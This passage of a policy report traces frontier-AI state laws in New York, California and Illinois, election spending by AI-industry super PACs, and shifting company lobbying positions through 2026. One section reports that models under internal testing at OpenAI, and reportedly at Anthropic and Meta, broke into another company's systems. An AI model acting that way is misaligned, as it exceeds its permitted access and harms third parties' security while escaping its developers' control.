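| State rules for a national industry | NetChoice, American Innovators Network | Yes | Yes | Kept, but closer to California's |

Hochul satisfied nearly every objection to terms that were in RAISE but not in SB 53. The main exception was the 72-hour deadline, which remains but now applies to far fewer events. She did not satisfy the objections that applied equally to SB 53, and could not have done so without giving up on a state transparency law altogether.

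Tech:NYC, which had criticized the June bill, welcomed the rewrite. On the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act, it called the alignment with California "a positive step" towards reducing conflicts between state laws. It had said in June that it supported balanced regulation, so it appears to have objected to the bill's specific terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support at the signing, according to IAPP. Lehane said OpenAI still preferred a single federal standard but that having New York join California was "a big step in the right direction". Anthropic welcomed having similar laws in two large states. Neither company had formally opposed the June bill, so their support was not quite a reversal. They also had little to lose by supporting the rewrite, because SB 53 was about to impose most of the same duties.

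The groups that had campaigned for a veto had less reason to be satisfied. In NetChoice's view, the law still compelled speech and let New York regulate a national industry. The AI Alliance had won the removal of the release ban, but the law still required safety plans that the group considered busy work. When the law was signed, IAPP reported that technology lobbying groups were promising to put more pressure on legislators who tried to regulate AI.

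## August 2025 to mid-2026: election money and the push for a federal override

Before Hochul decided what to do with the RAISE Act, some opponents of state AI laws were preparing to campaign against its author. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. In the same period, Andreessen Horowitz and other companies asked Congress to override state AI laws.

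### Who paid for Leading the Future

Fortune (2025) reported at the group's launch that it planned to put $100 million into the 2026 midterm elections. It would support friendly candidates of either party in state and federal races, and oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry back. According to Newsday (2026), the group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. It sends much of its money to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones.

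The committee actually received $50.1 million in contributions in 2025, according to its filing with the FEC, the federal election regulator. Its next filing, a *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), shows one more contribution, of $25 million, by the end of March. The table lists the main donors on both sides of the election fight and separates company money from personal money.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
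| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million in August 2025; $25 million in February 2026 | The firm's |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each in September 2025 | Personal |
| SV Angel, Ron Conway's investment firm | Leading the Future's network | $500,000 in October 2025 | The firm's |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 in August 2025 | The company's |
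| Anthropic | Public First Action, which supports AI safety laws | $20 million in 2026 | The company's |
| Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire | Support for Bores | About $3.5 million pledged | Personal |

OpenAI does not appear as a donor in either filing, so City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) went too far when it counted the company itself among the winners of the New York primary, though Brockman's role makes the link to the campaign understandable. Andreessen Horowitz's donations came from the firm, but some lists show them as personal donations because the filings attribute half of each payment to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders.

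NOTUS reported that the super PAC named Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, as a main donor in 2025, but he is not among the contributors in its filing for that year. He may have given to an affiliate.

The group has also announced far more money than its filings show. In April 2026, it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online tracker of political spending, still showed $80.8 million for the network's committees in early December. The difference may be pledges, or gifts to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

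New money also seems to have nearly stopped coming in during the spring. The main committee had $51.1 million at the end of March and passed $20 million to affiliates over the next three months. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it finished June with $31.5 million.

### The campaign against Bores

On November 17, 2025, Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, who was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The group's leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Hochul had not yet acted on RAISE, and its text still contained the release ban. Bores (2026) wrote that the group first promised to spend "millions" against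 him and, three weeks later, at least $10 million.

Think Big's advertisements were mostly about other issues. City & State (2026) reported that the group spent nearly $120,000 on a first attack advertisement in December and $326,000 on a second that was running by January. The second was about Bores's former job at Palantir and claimed that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores, who has said that he left Palantir because of its immigration work, sent a cease-and-desist letter calling the advertisement false and defamatory, but Think Big continued its campaign. Another Think Big advertisement, shown during a televised debate in June, called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests, according to Fortune (2026).

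None of these attacks targeted AI safety rules, probably because voters liked such rules. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* cited a June 2025 poll in which 84 percent of respondents in New York supported RAISE. The Palantir attack was also odd for this group, which had named a Palantir co-founder as one of its main donors.

By June 9, Think Big had spent $6.46 million against Bores, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) to the FEC. Citation Needed put the final figure at about $8.2 million, which was less than the group had threatened but more than a fifth of the $37.6 million the network spent on 50 races. Nearly all of the network's negative spending was against Bores. In the other 49 races it paid to support candidates, and more of that money went to Republicans than to Democrats.

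Newsday reported that Leading the Future had opposed Bores's original bill but "acceded to" the version that became law. Most of its spending against him came after that, when defeating him could no longer change RAISE. A defeat could still keep him out of Congress, where he had promised to regulate AI, and show other politicians that they might face similar opposition if they sponsored such a bill.

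Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, described the second purpose openly. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, paraphrases him as saying that Leading the Future wanted politicians to know it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. He thought the other side was also signaling that it would support politicians who led such a push. Chamber of Progress had asked Hochul to veto RAISE, so Kovacevich had no obvious reason to make the bill's opponents look bad.

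### Anthropic's money and Meta's committees

Anthropic entered the election as a company, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan nonprofit tied to three super PACs. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs the effort, told Newsday that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic's donation. By the end of June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The group's organizers credited a backlash against the attacks on candidates who favored regulation.

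Several groups spent money on Bores's behalf. Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network, told the FEC it had spent $3.90 million by June 9. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* also listed $1.9 million from a group called You Can Push Back and about $580,000 from Dream NYC. Larsen, an Anthropic investor, said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. City & State, citing Politico's count, put the final total at around $18 million, and Rogelberg put it at $19 million.

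Bores's supporters therefore outspent Think Big by more than two to one. Public First Action had many donors besides Anthropic, and Larsen made his own pledge, so the whole sum can't be attributed to Anthropic. But Anthropic's link to this spending is more direct than OpenAI's link to the attacks, because Anthropic donated as a company.

Kovacevich blamed Anthropic for the contest, telling Rogelberg that if the company had not tried to advance state laws, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." The order of events supports this only in part. Anthropic had published its transparency proposal a month before the super PAC Leading the Future appeared, and had written its cautious letter on SB 1047 a year earlier. It endorsed SB 53 and paid for election work only after the super PAC existed. Andreessen Horowitz had fought SB 1047 when Anthropic did not yet support it.

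The companies' own employees did not divide neatly either. Transformer's tracker shows these personal donations to Bores's campaign by early June:

| Employer | Contributions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 56 | $186,000 |
| Google | 30 | $73,800 |
| OpenAI | 21 | $57,500 |
| Microsoft | 8 | $23,000 |
| Meta | 7 | $16,250 |

So people at OpenAI were donating to a candidate whom their company's president, Brockman, was paying to defeat. Their donations were tiny next to his, but they are another reason not to treat either's spending as OpenAI's position. The company's own statement on the final RAISE Act, in December, had been favorable.

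Meta set up its own committees and is not among Leading the Future's listed donors. By early March 2026, Meta's committees had spent $1.6 million, compared with $11.3 million for Leading the Future's network and $3.0 million for Public First's, according to the tracker *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*. One of Meta's committees, Making Our Tomorrow, was then spending on four races in Illinois. Transformer listed no Meta committees in the Bores race.

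### The June primary

Bores lost on June 23, 2026, with 35 percent of the vote to 39 percent for Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 11 percent.

Leading the Future had defeated its first target, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored RAISE. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that he also supported a moratorium on building data centers. Carson had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that his own side would win either way. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

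It is also unclear whether the advertisements caused Bores's defeat. Lasher had the support of Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Rogelberg reported that Lasher was expected to win. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began. Calvin is a partisan in this fight, but Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* had similarly described Bores in November as far from the front of the field and the attention as a boost. Because about $18 million also came in on Bores's side, nobody can isolate the effect of the $8 million.

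The result is also weak evidence about whether industry spending deters state legislators from regulating AI. A legislator might notice that the industry spent millions against a bill's author and he lost, but also that a co-sponsor of the bill beat him and that safety groups had spent more than the industry. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won an election to the state senate. Josh Vlasto, a co-leader of Leading the Future, told Axios that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails."

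### What the companies wanted from Congress

By 2026, all the main companies involved said they wanted national rules. They disagreed about what those rules should require of developers and whether states should be able to act until Congress did.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the attempt failed that July. Matt Perault, Andreessen Horowitz's head of AI policy, said in the firm's *Who Regulates AI?*, a discussion recorded later that year, that the firm had supported the moratorium. He added that he understood why the word "moratorium" sounded to state legislators like an attack on their job.

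The firm wants states to police harmful uses of AI inside their borders, such as fraud, and Congress to make any rules about how companies build models. Perault argued that this division holds whether or not Congress has acted. Wiener and Bores had both defended their bills by pointing to federal inaction, but on Perault's view that inaction does not justify state rules for developers. Under this division, no government would make such rules if Congress never acted.

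In the same discussion, Kevin Frazier, the law professor who had interviewed Wiener a few months before, compared state rules on AI development to letting California redesign the engine of every car. He mentioned SB 53 as a possible example, "depending on who you ask". The comparison fits SB 53 poorly, because the law does not tell developers how to train a model. Its closest equivalent for cars would be a duty to publish crash-test procedures and report serious accidents. Cars are also an awkward choice because California has set its own emissions standards for decades, although the fact that it did so under special permission from Congress supports Frazier's side.

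In 2026, after the White House sent Congress recommendations for a federal law, Perault and his colleague Collin McCune returned to the subject in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*. Perault called "regulating use, not development" the cornerstone of the firm's approach. He welcomed the White House framework because it addressed fraud and contained few proposals to regulate development. He dismissed impact assessments and audits as "paperwork proposals" that burden start-ups, and doubted that an assessment would often prevent fraud.

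He is probably right about fraud, where the police can find the offender and a court can compensate the victim. But SB 53 and RAISE deal with catastrophes. Punishing whoever used the model does much less good after a catastrophic attack, especially if the attacker is dead or abroad. This is the main reason for putting duties on the developer beforehand, and the firm's principle does not address it.

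The firm was willing to accept some duties on developers if Congress imposed them. In December 2025, it proposed a national transparency standard requiring developers to disclose basic facts about a model, such as who made it and what it is for. Congress would also bar states from regulating development. The disclosures would have covered much less than SB 53's, which include a safety plan that the state can enforce.

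McCune also objected to rules that the largest laboratories might write for themselves. He described a scheme in which about ten of them would devise safety benchmarks for a regulator to approve, and warned that they could design the tests so that no start-up could compete. This warning about regulatory capture is more convincing than the one critics made about SB 53, because that law lets each developer choose its own tests.

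OpenAI also wanted protection from state laws in exchange for cooperating with federal agencies. It proposed this to the White House in March 2025, and Lehane's August letter to Newsom proposed much the same bargain for California. Unlike Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI was willing to accept state laws that resembled one another, as it showed in New York.

Meta's requests are less well documented. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the moratorium. Three months later, Meta called SB 53 a positive step. A company can prefer no state laws and still regard this one as tolerable.

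Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Amodei argued in the New York Times that June that AI was changing too quickly to go ten years without state laws unless Congress replaced them. He asked for a federal transparency standard and accepted that it could then override state laws. Anthropic therefore shared its rivals' eventual goal, but it wanted Congress to pass the standard before taking away the states' power to act. It also wanted the standard to cover how developers test for and manage serious risks.

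President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed RAISE. OpenAI and Anthropic still welcomed the New York law. McCune gave the president and his advisers "a lot of credit" for their work and noted that one of the advisers used to work at Andreessen Horowitz.

### How courts should weigh state AI laws

The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and Andreessen Horowitz turned to how judges would handle such cases. In April 2026, *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) argued that courts lack the information they need to apply the dormant Commerce Clause to AI.

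Their essay describes three ways a state law can violate the doctrine. It can favor local businesses over outsiders, which they concede AI laws rarely do. It can regulate conduct entirely in other states, though they consider the law on this point unsettled. Or it can fail the *Pike* test, which takes up most of the essay because judges must weigh a law's burdens against its benefits with almost no guidance on how to do so.

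In their example, a law that imposes $2 of cost for every $1 of benefit might survive, because the burden has to be "clearly" excessive, but nobody knows whether $3 or $4 would be too much. Some costs and benefits, such as a more fragmented market and better cybersecurity, are not even measured in the same units.

Ramaswamy and Perault propose to fill the gap mainly by collecting evidence:

- Before passing an AI law, legislators would publish estimates of its costs and benefits, along with the milder alternatives they had rejected.
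- Every six to twelve months afterwards, a government office would report on whether those estimates had proved right.
- Companies could report their compliance costs voluntarily, and could do so anonymously through a federal website.
- The White House office that reviews federal regulations would analyze state laws that the US attorney general or the commerce secretary had flagged as burdensome.
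- The federal government and state attorneys general would submit this evidence to courts, including attorneys general from states that had not passed the law.
- Judges would receive training in cost-benefit analysis.

This position is more modest than the firm's earlier one. In 2024, Ramaswamy was sure that SB 1047 would burden trade heavily and do California almost no good, despite having as little data on burdens and benefits as courts have. The essay also accepts that better evidence might lead courts to uphold some laws and strike down others, and says that the required statements should not become a barrier to legislating.

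Better evidence would still tend to help challengers. Missing data usually favors the state, because the challenger has to show that the burden is excessive. The proposed reviews would also measure costs much more easily than benefits when a law is meant to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a transparency law costs developers $5 million a year in total. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a billion-dollar disaster by half a percentage point. A review after twelve months could add up the $5 million quite accurately, but would almost certainly find no disaster, whether or not the law had helped. The essay sensibly asks legislators to state how uncertain their estimates are, but it does not say how a judge should weigh a benefit that nobody can observe.

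### Lawsuits

In April 2026, Musk's xAI filed a federal suit against Colorado's AI Act, which deals with algorithmic discrimination, arguing in part that it violates the Constitution's Commerce Clause. Ramaswamy and Perault wrote that the suit meant such a challenge was "no longer hypothetical". Their wording suggests that nobody in the industry had yet brought one against RAISE or against SB 53, which had been in force for more than three months.

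That essay cannot show whether anyone sued between April and December 2026. New York's law would have been an unlikely first target, since its duties begin only in January 2027. A challenge to SB 53 would also have been harder to win than one to SB 1047 or the June 2025 version of RAISE, because SB 53 does not ban the release of any model.

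## 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic back stricter state laws while trade associations object

Illinois was the next state to consider regulating frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic first supported opposing bills there. By May 2026 both companies supported SB 315, which copied most of California's and New York's rules and added yearly outside audits. The trade associations opposed it, mainly because of the audits.

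### A liability shield in Illinois

OpenAI first supported SB 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over the worst disasters. According to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, the bill applied to models trained with more than $100 million of computing. It covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in property damage, and cases where someone used a model to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer would not be liable if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

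SB 3444 would have taken away victims' existing right to sue for negligence. If a developer tests its model carelessly and somebody uses it to kill hundreds of people, the victims' families can currently sue and try to prove carelessness. The bill would have required them to prove that the developer meant to cause the harm or knowingly ignored a serious risk, which is much harder.

The developer would have given up very little in return. SB 53 had required the largest developers to publish safety plans and model reports since January, so they already met most of the condition. According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, SB 3444 also had no way to enforce the plan. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators write AI liability bills, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, another law professor, pointed out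 that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whether or not they were at fault. It is unclear whether courts would put AI development in that category, but SB 3444 required less of developers than even the ordinary negligence standard.

OpenAI gave two reasons for its support in April, though neither explains why the bill needed a shield. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework.

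Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish public safety and child protection plans and to report incidents. Its opposition to SB 3444 was consistent with its position in California in 2024, when it wanted developers to share liability if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe.

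#### OpenAI disavows the shield

In mid-May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (quoted in Miller, 2026, *It’s just a bill*). Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

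OpenAI's quoted statements from April do not mention the shield. But a company that supports a bill without reservation supports what is in it, and the shield was this bill's most important provision. Coordination is also an odd reason for choosing SB 3444. Its $100 million computing test matched neither SB 53 nor the rewritten RAISE Act, and neither law excuses developers from lawsuits. The rival bill was much closer to both laws.

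More likely, OpenAI either wanted the protection or had not thought hard enough about how it would look, and then backed away when people objected. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI had called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". The public record does not show which explanation is right. OpenAI dropped its support for the protection while Illinois legislators were still working on their bills, and it endorsed the much stricter SB 315 the same week.

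### Both companies accept outside audits

SB 315 had started in February as SB 3261, the bill Anthropic preferred. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, announced the new version on May 13, and OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for it, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026).

Anthropic also contributed to amendments made the following week, according to Schweikert, as did the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the bill. The amendments clarified who could carry out an audit and what it should include, and added protection for companies' proprietary information. They also moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028 and stated that the bill created no civil liability. The liability provision was a concession to companies, because Munis had described SB 3261 as making developers liable for serious harm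 to children.

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it unanimously on May 27. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 with Anthropic representatives present, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

This was a change of position for Anthropic, which in August 2024 had listed mandatory audits among its remaining worries about SB 1047. The Illinois version is easier to accept because it gives companies until 2028 and only checks their compliance. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, told Dougherty that a company could promise to do "A, B, C, and D", do all four, pass its audit and still release something dangerous.

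Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took the two endorsements as a sign that frontier companies did not expect compliance to be burdensome. That is probably right, but an outside auditor can discover that a company has broken its own plan, so OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a new risk of being caught.

### The associations' case against audits

At least six industry groups objected to SB 315. The first four in this table left letters or testimony.

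| Group | Date in 2026 | What it asked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TechNet | May 20 | Raised concerns about the audits in committee |
| Consumer Technology Association (CTA) | May 22 | Wait for results from California and New York |
| NetChoice | May 26 and June 2 | Reject the bill, or at least remove the audits |
| CCIA | June 5 | Veto the bill and study auditing first |
| American Innovators Network | May | Objected to the cost of audits and to departing from the other states' laws |
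| Chamber of Progress | Not stated | Opposed the bill because the audits were premature |

The trade associations argued that the Illinois bill required companies to buy a service that nobody sold. In NetChoice's testimony to a House committee, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) wrote that developers could either look for "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits" or face penalties of up to $3 million. The bill required "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody had written any for the safety of frontier models. TechNet's Ninia Linero told senators that private firms would be making "highly subjective determinations".

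CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) offered Virginia's approach as an alternative. Virginia had told a state department to study whether independent organizations could verify AI systems, whether objective ways of measuring risk existed, and whether the state could license the verifiers. CCIA wanted Illinois to answer similar questions before it required anything. NetChoice also suggested a study, with audits to begin only once the necessary standards and auditors existed.

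This objection has some merit. A company should not be fined because it could not find a qualified auditor, and a clause delaying the audits if none were available would have solved the problem. Senate Republican leader John Curran had complained on May 13 that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. The following week's amendments at least partly addressed that complaint.

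But the associations exaggerated how hard the audits would be. Auditors don't need a settled science of AI safety to check whether a company ran the tests it promised to run. In information security, they already compare a company's conduct with its written procedures. A vague plan makes the task more subjective, but the company writes the plan and can make it specific. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also argued that the delay until 2028 left time for an auditing profession to develop and that the law itself would encourage one. Auditors have little reason to train for this work until companies have to hire them.

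Bos also told the committee that SB 315 prohibited the release of models posing an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and did not define "unreasonable". The law Pritzker signed has no such ban. Bos may have been reading an earlier draft, since NetChoice left the complaint out of its veto request a week later.

#### Small companies again

The American Innovators Network repeated the argument it had used against RAISE. Its executive director, Jeremy Kudon, told legislators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. The audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but Kudon responded that this is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry.

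CTA (2026) made a similar mistake. It told Edly-Allen that four fifths of its more than 1,200 members were small businesses and early-stage companies, but almost none of those companies could be required to have an audit. CTA also warned that the bill would probably lower Illinois's place in CTA's own ranking of innovation-friendly states.

Kudon had a better point about consistency. He said the audits violated a principle of having "three states all following the same framework" in the first year of frontier legislation. Companies that had been told to expect matching laws now faced an extra requirement in one state. The argument was still surprising, coming from a network that had spent heavily to keep New York from passing any frontier law, although the version it fought was stricter than the one that became law.

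#### What they no longer argued

In 2025, NetChoice told Hochul that forcing developers to describe how they reduce risk was compelled speech. SB 315 contains the same duty, but NetChoice did not raise the free speech argument in either of its Illinois documents. In the veto request, Bos said Pritzker could instead use an amendatory veto, which returns a bill with specific changes, to remove only the section on audits. Bos also said that describing the bill as aligned with California and New York was misleading because the bill went "materially further".

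CCIA's letter was likewise almost entirely about audits. These objections concern specific terms and are narrower than those the same groups made a year earlier. The associations may have come to accept published safety plans. They may also have seen no point in fighting duties that their largest members already had in California and would soon have in New York.

#### Who the associations spoke for

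NetChoice said in both documents that its views did not necessarily represent those of its members, which include Google and Meta. Neither Dougherty nor Schweikert reported a position on SB 315 from Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

The investors' side was also divided. According to Transformer, Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, said it supported SB 315, but only after the bill had passed. Andreessen Horowitz funded both Leading the Future and the American Innovators Network, which ended up on opposite sides of the bill. Because the endorsement came after the final vote, it did more to support Leading the Future's claim to favor sensible regulation than to help SB 315.

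### What OpenAI meant by "reverse federalism"

OpenAI explained its support for state laws as "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws first and Congress later turns them into a national law. In Bordelon (2026), *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, a Politico interview published on May 20, Chris Lehane said the company was trying to get several big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard without Congress.

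Lehane said California and New York were going to regulate AI whatever OpenAI did, so the question was "what kind" of rules they would pass. His model was the technology industry's work on data privacy. Congress never passed a general privacy law, and lobbyists instead secured nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates disliked most of those laws because they did not let people sue over violations. Only the state attorney general can enforce SB 53 or the enacted RAISE Act, so people cannot sue over violations of those laws either.

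Bordelon wrote that California and New York had passed rules largely reflecting OpenAI's preferences after "substantial input" from its lobbyists. This probably overstates OpenAI's influence, because in 2025 the company had asked California to accept European or federal commitments in place of the state's own requirements, and Wiener granted only a small part of that request.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* described AI companies as trying to "work the refs". But Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's support for mandatory audits in Illinois.

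The strategy ends with Congress preempting the states. OpenAI's federal blueprint, published in June, proposed writing the state laws into federal law first, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. This would preserve the safety plans, incident reports and audits that the states had already required, but stop a fourth state from adding new requirements.

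In July, Lehane still seemed worried that states would add too much. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), he named three elements that states should share: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" and said that states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. On that view, Illinois had nearly reached the limit of what a state should do, but within six weeks OpenAI was asking California to go beyond that limit.

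### A request to make SB 53 stricter

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. OpenAI disclosed the break-in although no California rule required it to.

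SB 53 did not require the incident to be reported because most events are reportable only if somebody dies or is injured, and its exception for deceptive models does not cover tests. Developers therefore do not have to report a model that damages another company's security during an evaluation without hurting anyone.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to the law.

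This was a much bigger shift than supporting SB 315. The monitoring and security rules would have required developers to take particular precautions, which SB 53 does not. In that respect, OpenAI was asking for something closer to SB 1047, which it had opposed, though without that bill's duty of care or ban on dangerous releases.

The request also came in the final days of California's legislative session, and neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's spokesperson answered Politico's questions about it. The proposed change probably did not become law that year. OpenAI listed the California bills it was supporting on September 9, after the Legislature had finished, and did not include an amendment to SB 53. Lehane wrote only that the company had "advocated in California" for a duty to notify the victims of such break-ins.

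### Four more California bills

In the September 9 post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four bills that had already passed the Legislature. Newsom signed all of them.

| Bill | What it does | Signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 813 | Sets criteria for designating independent organizations that assess AI systems | September 9 |
| AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered ones from covered audits | September 9 |
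| SB 1119 | Requires risk assessments, outside audits and parental controls for children's use of companion chatbots | September 10 |
| AB 1864 | Makes gene-synthesis companies check their customers and orders | September 30 |

The dates come from StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) and the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

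OpenAI endorsed the two auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day Newsom signed them, too late to help them through the Legislature. It also had little to lose from three of the four bills. The auditing bills regulate people who assess AI, and neither appears to make a frontier developer hire an auditor. AB 1864 places its duties on companies that make genetic material or the equipment for producing it. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* wrongly described the bill as requiring AI models to follow screening standards.

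SB 1119 is different because it directly restricts products like ChatGPT. By default, a chatbot has to limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. The law is named after a 16-year-old Californian who died in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. On August 28, almost two weeks before Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI sent him a letter of support. In *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), OpenAI said further study would provide chances to "improve key provisions", so it apparently did not like everything in the bill.

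OpenAI and BSA, a trade association it belongs to, disagreed over the two auditing bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that BSA opposed both. BSA said California would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

BSA had opposed the audits in SB 53 a year earlier because the profession had no agreed standards, and it now opposed a state effort to set some. These positions are consistent if BSA thinks standards should come from national or international bodies, but together they leave states no option except to wait for those standards. California's new laws also supply some of what NetChoice and CCIA had found missing in Illinois, including registration and rules on auditors' independence, but they do not by themselves settle what an audit of a frontier model should test.

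### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the bills in the past but had reconsidered after the "recent jump in capabilities". AI was already speeding up some of the research used to build new models, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution". Lehane now wanted states to "raise the bar" until Congress acted, and he wrote that harmonizing their laws did not mean freezing them.

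OpenAI's circumstances had changed. It had paused some of its training and had just seen its own models do something the law did not anticipate. Companies can change their minds for good reasons, but critics offered two less flattering explanations.

One explanation for OpenAI's support is that stricter rules would hold back its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said monitoring requirements could create a "moat" around established developers if the rules eventually applied to more companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot".

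SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and in September Lehane asked Congress to regulate only a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories. A rule with that threshold would exempt most start-ups but cover Anthropic, Google, Meta and any other rival large enough to qualify. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it had an obvious interest in requiring those rivals to adopt similar ones. Anthropic had used much the same reasoning to support SB 53. Such rules serve the companies' own interests, but they also make everyone safer if the precautions work. Kimura thought both explanations could be true.

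The other explanation is that OpenAI was repairing its reputation. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that, after the break-in, the request could help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it cared about safety. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider noted that OpenAI could advertise how capable its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down.

The timing of the August request supports this reading, but the reading does not fully explain why OpenAI endorsed SB 315's audits in May, more than two months before the break-in. The company also had a reputation to repair then, after the outcry over SB 3444, but it had less need to endorse audits because it could have simply disavowed the shield.

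OpenAI has also changed its account of its position on SB 53. In October 2025, Jason Kwon said that the company "did not oppose" the bill. By September 2026, Lehane had written that OpenAI "has supported" it. The Next Web reported that this support came only after Newsom signed the bill. Calvin welcomed the August request because policymakers often overlook dangers from models still in development. But he called OpenAI's account of its earlier support "a little funny" and said that reverse federalism "seems kinda like normal federalism to me".

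Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that companies could not lament an irresponsible race while fighting "commonsense guardrails". He added that some of the companies now requesting regulation had wanted, less than a year earlier, to overturn most state AI laws. OpenAI's record since May is better than that, but it was among the companies that sought protection from state laws in 2025.

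### Positions at the end of 2026

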